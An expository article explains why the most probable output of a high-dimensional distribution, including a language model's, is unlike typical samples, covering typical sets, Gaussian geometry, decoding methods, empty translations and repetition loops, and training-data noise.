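# Why the most probable or highest-scoring output is unrepresentative in high dimensions

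## Background: the most probable outcome and the typical outcome

The mode of a probability distribution is its most probable outcome. When each outcome has many parts, such as the flips in a long series of coin flips, the pixels in an image or the words in a text, the mode can be quite unlike the outcomes the distribution usually produces. Information theorists and statisticians have known this for decades. It matters in machine learning because a model that generates text or images defines a probability distribution over an enormous number of possible outputs, and people often judge the model by one of its most probable outputs.

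If a coin lands heads 90% of the time and you flip it 100 times, the most probable sequence is 100 heads, because heads is more likely on every flip. That sequence has probability 0.9^100, so it occurs about 3 times in 100,000 runs of 100 flips. Any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails is less probable by a factor of 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. But there are about 17 trillion such sequences, and together they account for about 13% of all runs.

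Carpenter (2017), in a tutorial for the statistics software Stan, simulated a million runs of 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. The number of heads per run ranged from 59 to 96. No run came up all heads, although that sequence is about a trillion times more probable than any specific sequence with 80 heads.

### Surprisal, entropy and the typical set

Probabilities this small are awkward to compare, so information theory uses their logarithms. The surprisal of an outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability, measured in bits for base 2 logarithms and in nats for natural logarithms. An outcome with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Because the probabilities of independent events multiply, their surprisals add. For the 90% coin, heads has a surprisal of 0.152 bits and tails 3.322 bits.

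Entropy, usually written H, is the average surprisal of outcomes drawn from the distribution. For one flip of this coin it is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits, and for 100 flips it is 46.9 bits. Min-entropy is the surprisal of the most probable outcome alone, which is 0.152 bits for one flip and 15.2 bits for 100. Min-entropy cannot exceed entropy, because an average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it.

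Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, gave entropy this meaning and proved the result on which everything below depends. If sequences from a source are long enough, they all have a surprisal per symbol as close as one likes to the entropy per symbol, except for a set whose total probability is as small as one likes. This is now called the asymptotic equipartition property.

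For independent symbols the proof takes a few lines, and Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Elements of Information Theory*, present it as a direct consequence of the law of large numbers. Suppose X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ are independent draws from the same distribution p. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the individual probabilities, so its surprisal per symbol is

−(1/n) log p(X₁, …, Xₙ) = (1/n) [−log p(X₁) − log p(X₂) − … − log p(Xₙ)].

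The right-hand side is an average of n independent random numbers, each with expected value H by the definition of entropy. By the law of large numbers, the probability that this average is within any fixed distance of H approaches 1 as n grows. So the surprisal per symbol of a long random sequence is almost certain to be close to H.

For a given tolerance ε, the typical set contains every sequence whose surprisal per symbol is within ε of H. For long sequences, this set holds almost all the probability, yet it is small compared with the set of all sequences. Each member has a probability of at least 2^(−n(H+ε)), and the probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so the set has at most 2^(n(H+ε)) members. Shannon concluded that, for most purposes, long sequences can be treated as if there were just 2^(nH) of them, all equally probable. For 100 flips of the 90% coin, that would be about 2^47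 sequences out of 2^100.

*The Source Coding Theorem*, a chapter of MacKay's (2003) textbook on information theory, lists fifteen random sequences from this same coin, with the labels of the two sides swapped. Their surprisals range from 37.3 to 65.9 bits, around the entropy of 46.9 bits. The most probable sequence has a surprisal of 15.2 bits, well below all fifteen, and the least probable, 100 tails, has one of 332.1 bits.

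MacKay also warns against taking the word "equipartition" literally. With 100 flips and a tolerance of 0.29 bits, the typical set contains every sequence with 1 to 19 tails, yet a sequence with one tail is 9^18 times as likely as one with nineteen. Probabilities within the set are similar only on a logarithmic scale, and only relative to the sequence length n, because the spread in total surprisal grows with the square root of n while the total grows with n.

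The theorem does not require independent symbols. Shannon stated it for ergodic sources, which are roughly those that are statistically homogeneous, so that any long stretch of output has the same letter frequencies as any other. It can fail for what Shannon called a mixed source, which picks one of several component sources at the start and uses it throughout. If the components have different entropies, long outputs settle at different levels of surprisal per symbol, and no single band contains them all. Whether real images and text concentrate in one band has to be determined empirically.

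### When the mode falls outside the typical set

A simple test follows from these definitions. The mode has the lowest surprisal of any outcome, namely the min-entropy, and this is at most the entropy. So it can leave the typical set in only one direction, by being too unsurprising. It lies outside exactly when

entropy per symbol − min-entropy per symbol > ε.

For the 90% coin, the difference is 0.469 − 0.152 = 0.317 bits. This is slightly more than MacKay's tolerance of 0.29, so the all-heads sequence is outside the typical set, while a sequence with a single tail is inside. At 100 flips this result depends partly on the choice of ε, but the dependence weakens as the sequence gets longer. At 1,000 flips, a tolerance of 0.09 gives about the same guaranteed share of the probability, and the typical set then runs from 72 tails to 128, which leaves the all-heads sequence far outside. In general,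 the difference between entropy and min-entropy per flip stays fixed as the number of flips, n, grows, while the tolerance needed to capture most of the probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The table applies the test to four coins. The scatter column gives the standard deviation of surprisal per flip across random runs of 100 flips, which is a natural scale for ε. Entropies are in bits.

| Chance of heads | Entropy per flip | Min-entropy per flip | Difference | Scatter over 100 flips | Chance that 100 flips give all heads |
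|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 × 10^−31 |
| 80% | 0.722 | 0.322 | 0.400 | 0.080 | 2 × 10^−10 |
| 90% | 0.469 | 0.152 | 0.317 | 0.095 | 3 × 10^−5 |
| 99% | 0.0808 | 0.0145 | 0.0663 | 0.0660 | 0.37 |

In 100 flips of the 80% coin, the most probable sequence, all heads, has five standard deviations more heads than the average. The gap is a little over three standard deviations for the 90% coin and one for the 99% coin, which lands all heads in 37% of runs. That probability falls as the number of flips grows, and for 10,000 flips of the 99% coin it is about 10^−44.

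The mode falls outside the typical set, but it belongs to the smallest set that holds 99% of the probability. That set is built by taking sequences from the most probable down until their total reaches 99%, so it contains the mode by construction. Cover and Thomas use the 90% coin to show that all heads belongs to the smallest high-probability set but not to the typical set, and that the two sets are nearly the same size for long sequences. The choice between them makes no practical difference, since the mode contributes almost nothing to the total probability.

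### Density and volume

When values are continuous, as with pixel brightness or random noise, any exact point has probability zero. Points can still differ in density, the probability per unit of volume, and the mode is the point where density is highest.

The standard example is a Gaussian in many dimensions, where a point's D coordinates are drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density at distance r from the center is proportional to e^(−r²/2), so it is highest at the center, where every coordinate is zero. The squared distance of a random draw is a sum of D squares that each average 1, so by the law of large numbers it will be close to D. In 1,000 dimensions it is 1,000 give or take about 45, which puts draws about 31.6 from the center with a spread of about 0.7. Draws almost never land near the center, even though the density there is about e^500,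 or 10^217, times the density at a typical draw.

The probability of a region is its density multiplied by its volume. *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Betancourt, 2017) illustrates the effect of volume by dividing each axis into three equal pieces. The middle piece is a third of the whole in one dimension, a ninth in two, and 1/27 in three. In 1,000 dimensions, it is 3^−1000 of the whole. Likewise, a thin shell at distance r from the center has a volume proportional to r^(D−1) in D dimensions, so the probability of landing in it is proportional to r^(D−1) × e^(−r²/2). As r increases, the first factor rises and the second falls. In 1,000 dimensions, their product peaks at r = √999, again about 31.6.

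The ball that reaches halfway out to that shell has 2^−1000, or about 10^−301, of the volume of the ball that reaches all the way. The density in the smaller ball is at most about 10^217 times the density at the shell, so the smaller ball holds less than one part in 10^83 of the larger ball's probability.

The test used for the coin also works here, with differential entropy (the version of entropy for densities) in place of ordinary entropy. Each coordinate of a standard Gaussian has a differential entropy of ½ log(2πe), about 1.419 nats, and the surprisal at the mode, which is the center, is ½ log(2π), about 0.919 nats per coordinate. The difference is half a nat per coordinate in any number of dimensions, but the standard deviation of the surprisal per coordinate among random draws is about 0.71/√D nats, which shrinks as the number of dimensions D grows. The mode is therefore a fairly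 ordinary draw in one dimension, but in 1,000 dimensions its surprisal is about 22 standard deviations below the average.

Carpenter checked this by simulation, with 10,000 draws in each of fifteen dimensionalities from 1 to 256. Already at 16 dimensions the middle 99% of distances ran from about 2 to 6. At 256 dimensions the median draw had a log density of −363, against −235 at the mode. Statisticians run into the same geometry when they explore the plausible settings of a model's parameters by random sampling: as *A Conceptual Introduction to Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods* (2019) explains, most of the samples sit in a shell some way from the setting with the highest density. It comes up in current work on generative models as well. *StressDream* (2026), a paper on steering models that generate video for testing control policies, defines a typical set for its Gaussian noise because the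 noise vector of highest density, all zeros, is one that sampling would practically never produce. (Density, unlike the probability of a region, also depends on the choice of coordinates, so its peak can move when the coordinates change.)

### Two meanings of "unrepresentative"

Any particular long sequence of flips almost never occurs, and the mode, all heads, is the most probable of them. A run of 100 flips with 91 heads is ordinary, but the exact order of those heads and tails had a probability of less than one in a trillion. Rarity therefore cannot be what makes the mode unrepresentative.

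The mode is unrepresentative with respect to a property, such as the number of heads or the length of the longest run, if its value for that property falls outside the range where nearly all random draws fall. The all-heads sequence has 100 heads, while random draws have 90, give or take 3. Its longest run of heads is the entire sequence, which is true of no other outcome.

Any outcome can look freakish if one picks the property after seeing it, for instance "agrees with this exact list of flips". The property therefore has to be chosen beforehand, and there has to be some reason to care about it apart from the outcome under discussion. The typical-set test uses surprisal per symbol. For the coin, this also determines the number of tails, since the surprisal of a 100-flip sequence is 15.2 bits plus 3.17 bits for each tail. No such formula links surprisal to the other properties of text and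 images. A sentence can be unusually probable without being unusual in its grammar or accuracy, so those properties have to be checked directly.

*StressDream* describes a typical sample as one for which a collection of statistics, beyond just its likelihood, all take values close to their expected ones. The choice of statistics matters, as a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions shows. The average coordinate of a random draw is 0, give or take 0.03, and at the center it is exactly 0, so the center is representative by that measure. But the average squared coordinate is 1, give or take 0.045, for a random draw and 0 at the center. Someone who looked only at the center would get the distribution's location right but conclude that it has no spread.

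Vowels (2022), in *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal*, recounts how Gilbert Daniels searched the body measurements of 4,063 men for the US Air Force's "average man". Daniels compared the men on ten dimensions, including stature, sleeve length and thigh circumference, and none was close to the average on all ten. The average and the mode can differ, but they coincide for a Gaussian. A pilot near the average on every measurement would have been an outlier, and Vowels argues that outlier detection methods should flag points too close to the average as well as points too far from it.

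In some cases the mode does represent the draws. With a fair coin all sequences are equally probable, so each one is a mode, and picking a mode at random is the same as flipping the coin. With a nearly deterministic source, such as the 99% coin over 100 flips, the mode is a common outcome, and most other draws differ from it in one or two places. Even a mode that is odd in some respects can be a good guide to others. For the 90% coin, the all-heads sequence shows that the coin favors heads and matches nine flips out of ten on average, but it doesn't show how often tails comes up.

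### How a language model assigns probability, and four ways to get text from it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. As Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, set out in their survey of generation methods, the probability of a whole text is the product of these next-token probabilities:

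p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2, given token 1) × p(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

Each factor also depends on the prompt, and the end of the text counts as a token with its own probability. The surprisal of a text is then the sum of the surprisals of its tokens, as with coin flips, except that the probabilities change at every step.

A toy model with few options can show how the main ways of producing text differ. Suppose a model answers a question with "Yes" as its first token 60% of the time and "No" the other 40%. After "Yes", it continues with one of five explanations, the most likely of which has a probability of 25%. After "No", it stops immediately with a probability of 90%.

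Plain sampling draws each next token at random according to the model's probabilities. Each text then appears as often as its probability under the model, so 60% of the sampled answers begin with "Yes" and 36% are just "No". A large batch of samples can therefore be used to estimate how often the model produces any given kind of output.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Here it picks "Yes" and then the most likely explanation, which gives a text with probability 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. The exact mode is "No" with no explanation, which has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Greedy decoding misses it because it chooses the first token without considering what follows. Welleck and colleagues therefore class it as an approximate method for maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding, the field's usual name for searching for the most probable text.

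Beam search lowers the risk of that mistake by keeping several partial texts at each step. With a beam of two, it keeps both "Yes" and "No" after the first step, extends each, compares the products and finds the bare "No". A beam of one is greedy decoding. Wider beams usually come closer to the mode, but no fixed width guarantees finding it, because the search may drop the beginning of the mode while its probability is still low compared with the alternatives.

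To be certain of finding the exact mode, a search must rule out every alternative. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 texts of 20 tokens, far too many to list. A search can skip most of them because adding tokens never raises a text's probability. Once it has found a complete text with probability 0.36, it can drop any partial text whose probability is already lower. Exact search still takes a lot of computation, and what people call a model's most probable output usually comes from greedy decoding or beam search instead.

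Chatbots often use methods that fall between seeking the most probable output and sampling from the model's original distribution. Sampling at a low "temperature" shifts probability toward the most likely next token, and at a temperature of zero it becomes greedy decoding. Nucleus sampling discards the least probable tokens at each step and draws from the rest. Neither method gives an unbiased draw from the original distribution.

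In the toy example, the mode is "No" while most draws begin with "Yes", so the most probable output can differ from the typical one even in a text of one or two tokens. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) extends the equipartition argument to long texts from language models by comparing each text with its own baseline, the average entropy of the next-token distributions the model produced while generating it. For a long sampled text, the surprisal per token is very likely to be close to this baseline, because each token's expected surprisal equals the entropy of the distribution it is drawn from, and over many tokens the deviations largely cancel. The baseline can differ between texts, so this version of the result does not require all texts to have the same surprisal per token.

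If the 90% coin were a language model, greedy decoding would produce 100 heads, which is also the exact mode because the flips are independent. In a real model, each greedily decoded token has a surprisal equal to the min-entropy of the next-token distribution, while a sampled token's surprisal equals the full entropy on average. The two are almost equal where the model is nearly certain of the next token, as in the middle of a long word or a memorized quotation, so greedy text there is about as surprising as sampled text. Where many continuations are plausible, the min-entropy is lower than the entropy, and over a few hundred tokens of open-ended prose the differences can add up to make greedy text far less surprising than anything sampling from the same model would be likely to produce.

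## First view: the mode is unrepresentative even when the model is perfect

On the first view, even a perfect model can have a strange mode, so a strange mode is no evidence that a model is faulty. If a model learned the distribution of human writing exactly, nobody could tell its samples from text that people wrote. Its most probable text would still differ from those samples, because samples contain a normal share of unlikely choices and the mode contains hardly any. People who hold this view blame strange outputs on searching for the most probable text.

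A greedy token's surprisal is the min-entropy of the model's distribution at that step, which is below the entropy unless every possible token is equally likely. Greedy text therefore carries less information than the entropy at almost every step, and the shortfall adds up over the text.

Suppose that at each of 100 steps the top token has a probability of 0.8 and four others have 0.05 each. The top token's surprisal is 0.32 bits and the entropy is 1.12 bits. The greedy text, which takes the top token at every step, has a total surprisal of 32 bits, while sampled texts average 112 bits with a standard deviation of 16. A sampled text usually has a different token at about 20 of the steps, and only about 2 samples in 10 billion match the greedy text exactly. In a real model, the mode can differ from the greedy text, but its total surprisal is never higher.

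Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, separates the question of why random draws miss the mode from the question of why one would not want the mode anyway. Draws miss it because the probabilities of successive words multiply. If the leading word has a probability of 0.45 at every step, about 1 draw in 270 reproduces the most probable seven-word path, and about 1 in 5 × 10^34 reproduces the hundred-word path. (The paper prints smaller probabilities, which fit a leading word at 0.42.) This rarity alone is weak evidence that the mode is unrepresentative, since every other path is even rarer. The paper's comparison with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time is stronger evidence, because the most probable run is all heads, while a typical long run has about 10% tails.

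Aboulalaâ argues that the mode is undesirable because a maximally predictable text gives its reader almost no information. This is a claim about what readers value, so testing it requires experiments, and those done so far have used noticeably imperfect models.

### The empty translation

The most extreme example comes from machine translation. Translation systems normally used beam search, and it was unclear how often it missed the mode. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a search that always finds the mode if it runs to the end. It starts with the beam search output and drops partial translations that are already less probable than the best complete translation found so far. They ran it on 2,169 English news sentences with an English-to-German Transformer model.

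For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was the empty string. Exact search, which returns the mode, scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure out of 100 of overlap with a human translation. Beam search with a width of ten scored 30.3. It missed the mode for 57.7% of the sentences, and widening the beam to 100 reduced this only to 53.6%. The system was usable because beam search so often failed to find the mode. In three other networks, the empty string was the mode for 26% to 48% of the sentences.

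Length explains much of this. An empty translation consists of one improbable token, the end marker, while the probability of a real translation shrinks with every token. If the top token has a probability of 0.7 at each step, the greedy translation has a probability of about 1 in 1,250 at 20 tokens and 1 in 1.6 million at 40. An empty string with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would be less probable than the 20-token translation but more probable than the 40-token one. Stahlberg and Byrne found that the mode was almost always empty for source sentences longer than 40 tokens, which fits this pattern.

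Ruling out the shortest translations did not help much. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter of the source length, many of the modes were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source. But when they fixed the length to that of the beam search output, exact search and beam search both scored 37.0 on the 48% of the test set that they could search in a reasonable time. Dividing each translation's log probability by its length, a common remedy, produced translations of about the right length and a score of 36.4. So the most probable translation of a sensible length was about as good as beam search's. Stahlberg and Byrne still blamed the model, which they thought does not properly account for whether a translation conveys the original's content.

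Eikema and Aziz, in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020), disputed that diagnosis. The mode is only one of an enormous number of outcomes, and often a rare one, so its defects are weak evidence about the rest of the distribution. A model whose mode is too short may still produce translations of the right length on average. To test this, they trained models to translate between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, and drew 1,000 plain samples for every test sentence. If the beam search output represented the distribution well, it should appear among the samples.

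| Test sentences | Share of sentences whose beam search output appeared in the samples | Share of total probability that the distinct samples covered |
|---|---|---|
| Held out from the training data, all languages | 54–92% | 16–58% |
| News, German and English | 44–49% | 7–9% |
| Separate test set, Sinhala and Nepali | 5–8% | 0.2–0.9% |

For 42% to 47% of the news sentences, all 1,000 samples were different, so no single translation stood out.

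Empty translations were rarer still. On held-out data, the samples included at least one empty translation for 7% to 29% of sentences, depending on the language pair, and those sentences had an average of 1.2 empty samples each. If every sentence had the same chance of an empty translation, these rates would imply a chance of between 1 in 13,000 and 1 in 3,000 per sample. A user who samples would therefore seldom see an empty translation, yet it could still be more probable than any proper translation of a long sentence. Eikema and Aziz did not run exact search, so they could not be certain of their models' modes. The samples matched human translations reasonably well in length and word choice, whereas beam search output was usually too short.

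This is good evidence that a model can have a strange mode and ordinary samples, but it does not show that the model is free of errors. A competent translator does not leave one in every few thousand sentences blank, so a perfect model of competent translation would presumably give the empty string a much lower probability. Contaminated training data may explain the difference.

The samples were also worse translations than the beam search output. On METEOR, another measure of overlap with a human translation, single samples scored 20.5 for English-to-German news and beam search scored 34.9. Eikema and Aziz recommend plain sampling to study a model, but they favor choosing the final translation by minimum Bayes risk, which picks the candidate most similar, on average, to the samples.

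### Repetition in open-ended text

When the input allows many different outputs, as in continuing a story, the usual failure is repetition. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave the openings of web pages to GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. The table shows the paper's perplexities, a standard measure of how predictable text is to a model, converted to average surprisal.

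| Text | Surprisal per token, in bits | Repetitive continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.6 | 0.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 0.6 | 73.7% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 0.6 | 28.9% |
| Plain sampling | 4.5 | 0.2% |
| Nucleus sampling, keeping 95% of the probability | 3.7 | 0.4% |

One prompt was about scientists who discover English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search soon began repeating the name of a Mexican university and never stopped. Wider beams reduced repetition, but largely because the texts got shorter. With a width of 64 or more, the model ended its text immediately, much as the translation model had.

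Human text had about six times the surprisal of greedy text. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that this difference is intrinsic to language, because people avoid stating the obvious, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed of conversation, and so don't write the most predictable text. The researchers thought larger models were unlikely to solve the problem if they were also trained to predict one word at a time.

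The table also shows that GPT-2 was imperfect. If it had matched the distribution of human text, plain samples and human text would have had the same average surprisal, but they differ by 0.9 bits. Aboulalaâ attributes the problem with plain samples to implausible tokens. If these hold 3% of the probability at each step, a sample of 500 tokens is practically certain to include at least one, which then becomes part of the context for everything that follows. Nucleus sampling, which a perfect model would not need, removes most of those tokens, so its output comes closer to human text on this measure.

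The first view only partly explains loops. The top token's surprisal is never higher than the entropy, which explains why greedy text is too predictable before a loop starts, but not why the loop reinforces itself. Holtzman and colleagues found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs. Deep inside a loop, the model gives the next token a probability close to 1, so the entropy of each step is nearly as low as the top token's surprisal. A long loop is therefore quite typical by the standard of its own steps, and even plain sampling would mostly continue it. A perfect model might also reinforce loops, since a person who has written the same line three times may well be writing a refrain, but results from GPT-2 can't show whether it would.

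### Steady information and rated quality

Psycholinguists argue that speakers do best to convey information at a fairly steady rate, because a very predictable word wastes the listener's time and a very surprising one may cause misunderstanding. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to language models in *Locally Typical Sampling*. They hypothesized that each word of natural text should have a surprisal close to the entropy of the model's distribution at that point, and found that the difference between the two clustered around zero in human-written text for three tasks.

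This goes further than the equipartition property, which concerns the total surprisal of a long text and allows any mix of predictable and surprising words. For example, no single flip of the 90% coin has a surprisal near the entropy, but an ordinary run reaches about the expected total because a few very surprising flips offset the many predictable ones. Whether people write more evenly than that is an empirical question.

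Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, tested whether readers prefer text with a normal amount of information. Raters scored stories and news summaries from several decoding methods, along with the human originals. The researchers estimated the model's entropy for each prompt from 100 samples. The human texts and the best-rated generated texts had total surprisals close to this entropy, while the worst-rated texts tended to have much lower surprisals. Texts with surprisals within one standard deviation of the entropy received significantly higher ratings than the others.

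Fewer than 5% of the rated texts were on the high-surprisal side of the range, so the study mainly compares typical texts with overly predictable ones. The predictable stories were also obviously repetitive. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (Wiher, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) used the same kind of model and the same prompts, and found that 88% to 98% of the stories from greedy decoding and beam search ended in loops. Raters may have been marking down the repetition, so it is hard to say how they would have rated a highly predictable story that did not repeat itself.

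Wiher and colleagues compared five tasks and found no single relation between probability and quality. More probable text was worse in story generation but better in translation and summarization. Summaries from beam search averaged 5.2 on an eight-point scale, while plain samples averaged 1.8. The first view is consistent with this difference, because a source text leaves fewer choices open and so narrows the gap between entropy and min-entropy. But it doesn't explain why plain samples were so bad, since samples from a perfect model would be as good as the human summaries it learned from.

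Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, tried to find the point at which higher probability stops improving text. They asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 continuations by GPT-2 Large, chosen to cover a wide range of probabilities. All were 30 tokens long, so length could not affect the result. Ratings rose with log probability up to −58.09, which is about 2.8 bits per token, and fell after that. Zhang and colleagues call this decline the likelihood trap. For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons football team, a sensible continuation had a log probability of −74, while one that mostly repeated the prompt had −14.

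Less than 0.5% of the model's probability lies beyond the turning point. Among the remaining samples, higher probability meant better text on average. The most probable texts were poor, but this doesn't show that typical text is best, because the best-rated texts were more probable than nearly everything the model would produce by plain sampling. A flawed model could produce this pattern. If GPT-2 gives too much probability to bad tokens, its typical text is worse than it should be, and moving toward the mode helps until the text becomes repetitive.

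Zhang and colleagues then built a sampler that favored more probable whole texts and threw out any past the turning point. It did worse than methods that adjust the probabilities one token at a time. So even before the turning point, the probability of a whole text was only a rough guide to its quality.

### Locally typical sampling

In *Locally Typical Sampling*, Meister and colleagues also proposed a way to generate text with a steadier rate of information. At each step, the method computes the entropy of the next-token distribution and ranks the tokens by how close their surprisal is to that entropy. It keeps tokens, closest first, until their total probability reaches a threshold τ, then rescales their probabilities to sum to 1 and samples one of them.

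At a step where one token has a probability of 0.3 and seventy others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 5.17 bits. The most probable token has a surprisal of 1.74 bits, which is 3.43 below the entropy. Each of the others has a surprisal of 6.64 bits, which is only 1.47 above the entropy, so the method ranks them all ahead of the most probable token. If τ is 0.2, it keeps twenty of the seventy, gives each a probability of 1/20, and drops the most probable token, whereas nucleus sampling would always keep it.

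The result depends heavily on τ. The seventy tokens have a combined probability of 0.7, so any higher threshold also brings back the top token. At 0.95, the method keeps every token and the step becomes plain sampling. The paper found 0.2 best for stories and 0.95 best for summaries.

Aboulalaâ writes that the method deliberately avoids the mode, but this is true only of some distributions. On the 90% coin, the surprisal of heads is 0.32 bits from the entropy, and that of tails is 2.85 bits away. For any τ up to 0.9, the method keeps only heads, so it always produces the all-heads sequence, which is the mode. Meister and colleagues themselves say that where the model is confident, the tokens that survive are likely to be the most probable ones.

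Human raters scored the method about as highly as the alternatives. On a five-point scale, stories from GPT-2 Large averaged 4.15 with τ at 0.2, against 4.13 for nucleus sampling at its best setting and 4.12 for human-written stories. The standard errors were 0.02. Summaries averaged 4.32 with τ at 0.95, slightly below the 4.35 for beam search. These gaps are too small to be real evidence that steadier information makes better text. The method had a clearer advantage in reliability. Repetition in its stories stayed near the human level for most values of τ, while repetition with the other methods varied much more with their settings.

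Typical sampling has not displaced those methods. Aboulalaâ describes it as less widely adopted than nucleus sampling. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, lists nucleus sampling, temperature and top-k sampling (which keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens) as the common ways to generate text at random. According to Aboulalaâ, users now cannot change the default sampling settings on several frontier models, so outsiders cannot easily test alternatives on them.

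### What the view predicts

If the first view is right, better models will still have strange modes. As a model improves, its entropy per token should approach that of human writing, which is well above zero because even an ideal reader often cannot guess the next word. Some words in open-ended text are much more likely than others, so the gap between entropy and min-entropy remains no matter how good the model is.

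Holtzman and colleagues made a similar prediction, but partly for a weaker reason. They argued that training on one word at a time forces a model toward the lowest common denominator. But the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of each word given the words before it, so a model trained this way could in principle get both exactly right. The prediction still holds for such a model because the most probable text in the human distribution is also unlike what people typically write.

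This view predicts only that, for long, open-ended text, the mode will be more predictable than what people write. It does not predict that the mode will be blank or stuck in a loop, so those defects could disappear from better models without refuting the view. If they persisted, they might have some other cause.

The claim that nobody would want the mode is easier to test. Readers could compare the most probable texts that a search can find with samples from the same model, provided they cannot tell those samples from human writing. If they found the most probable texts just as natural and informative, the mathematics would still hold, but the mode's low surprisal would matter much less than this view implies.

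## Second view: strange modes come from faulty models and data

On the second view, a blank or repetitive mode comes from bad training data or errors in learning. The first view explains why the most probable text should be unusually predictable, but not why it is so often blank, since a plain, correct translation is predictable too.

### A trace of noise in the data

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that a few bad training examples can make the mode a bad output even if the model learns its training distribution perfectly. Suppose a scientific paper has 2^100 possible abstracts, all equally good and equally likely, and one training document per million is blank. A perfect model gives the blank text a probability of 10^−6 and each abstract a probability of about 8 × 10^−31. The blank text is then the mode, about 10^24 times as probable as any single abstract,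 even though it would appear on average only once in a million samples.

More generally, suppose k bad texts share a fraction ε of the data equally and N good texts share the rest equally. Each bad text has probability ε/k and each good one (1 − ε)/N, so each bad text is more probable than each good one when ε > k/(N + k). With ten bad texts and 20 possible translations of a simple sentence, this requires more than a third of the data to be bad. With ten bad texts and 2^100 possible abstracts, a fraction of about 8 × 10^−30 is enough. Yoshida and colleagues call such bad texts low-entropy distractors, because there are few of them. One example is a translation that just copies its source, since each source has only one exact copy.

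This argument relies on the geometry described in the first view. Noise can become the mode only if good text spreads its probability so thinly that a single noisy text with a millionth of the total is more probable than any good one. A blank text that makes up one document in a million has a surprisal of 20 bits. Even greedy text from GPT-2 Large exceeds 20 bits after about 33 tokens, which makes it less probable than the blank text.

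But spreading probability thinly over many abstracts would not make the mode unrepresentative without the noise. Without the blank text, all 2^100 abstracts are modes, and picking one at random is the same as sampling. Adding the blank text lowers the min-entropy from 100 bits to 20 while leaving the entropy almost unchanged.

Other kinds of noise damage samples but not the mode. Yoshida and colleagues imagine good 100-word stories in which each word has a 10% chance of being misspelled. The average sample has ten errors, and only about 1 in 38,000 has none. (The paper gives this chance as 10^−100, but that is the chance that every word is misspelled.) The most probable version of any story is still the one without errors, just as all heads is the most probable sequence for the 90% coin. Here the mode is unrepresentative because it is better written than a typical sample.

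### Searching for good text beneath the noise

Yoshida and colleagues used Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search to find the modes of five models. The last three models in the table have the same 7-billion-parameter design and received the same 1,000 instructions.

| Model | Inputs with an empty mode |
|---|---|
| MarianMT, Chinese-to-English translation | 57.7% |
| GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, trained further on short stories | 28.7% |
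| LLaMA, a base model | 70.7% |
| Alpaca, LLaMA trained further to follow instructions | 16% |
| Guanaco, another such version of LLaMA | 7.7% |

Some of the other modes were also defective. For 46 prompts, Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output". This looks like a leftover from a dataset, which fits the noise argument well. Guanaco's mode was often a piece of the prompt. When base LLaMA's mode wasn't empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with a single answer.

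In the translation model, the probability of an empty output fell as the source sentence got longer, but the empty output was more often the mode. The probability of any one proper translation must therefore have fallen faster. The noise argument predicts this, but so does any other explanation in which the empty string keeps a small probability for long sentences.

If only a few defective outputs rank above the good text, excluding them should make a good output the most probable. So the researchers searched for the most probable output of a fixed length. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the overall mode was the empty output, with a probability of about 1 in 2,700. The most probable output of four tokens was "Four people died". At twelve tokens it was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", with a probability of about 1 in 15,000. Nearly all such outputs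 were fluent and relevant once the length allowed a full sentence. This is good evidence that the translation model's most probable texts are not all bad. But exact search took so much computation that the outputs were limited to twelve tokens, which is too short to reveal the kind of loop that GPT-2 fell into over 200 tokens.

For longer outputs and other defects, they changed the score that beam search uses. They wanted to rank partial texts by their probability given that the finished text will have some attribute, such as good quality. By Bayes' rule, this is the same as ranking them by

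log p(partial text) + log p(finished text will have the attribute, given the partial text).

A small classifier estimates the second term. For base LLaMA, the researchers trained it on outputs scored as good or bad by a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a text. On 248 instructions, human raters preferred the guided output 55% of the time and ordinary beam search 30.5% of the time. Even where ordinary beam search returned some text, the reward model scored the guided output higher 60% of the time and lower 19% of the time, so the gain did not come only from avoiding blank outputs.

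One could object that this result is weak evidence about the model's mode, and the researchers themselves call it suggestive. A quality filter favors good text whether or not that text was just below the mode in probability. Even a clean mode need not be representative, since it would still be unusually predictable.

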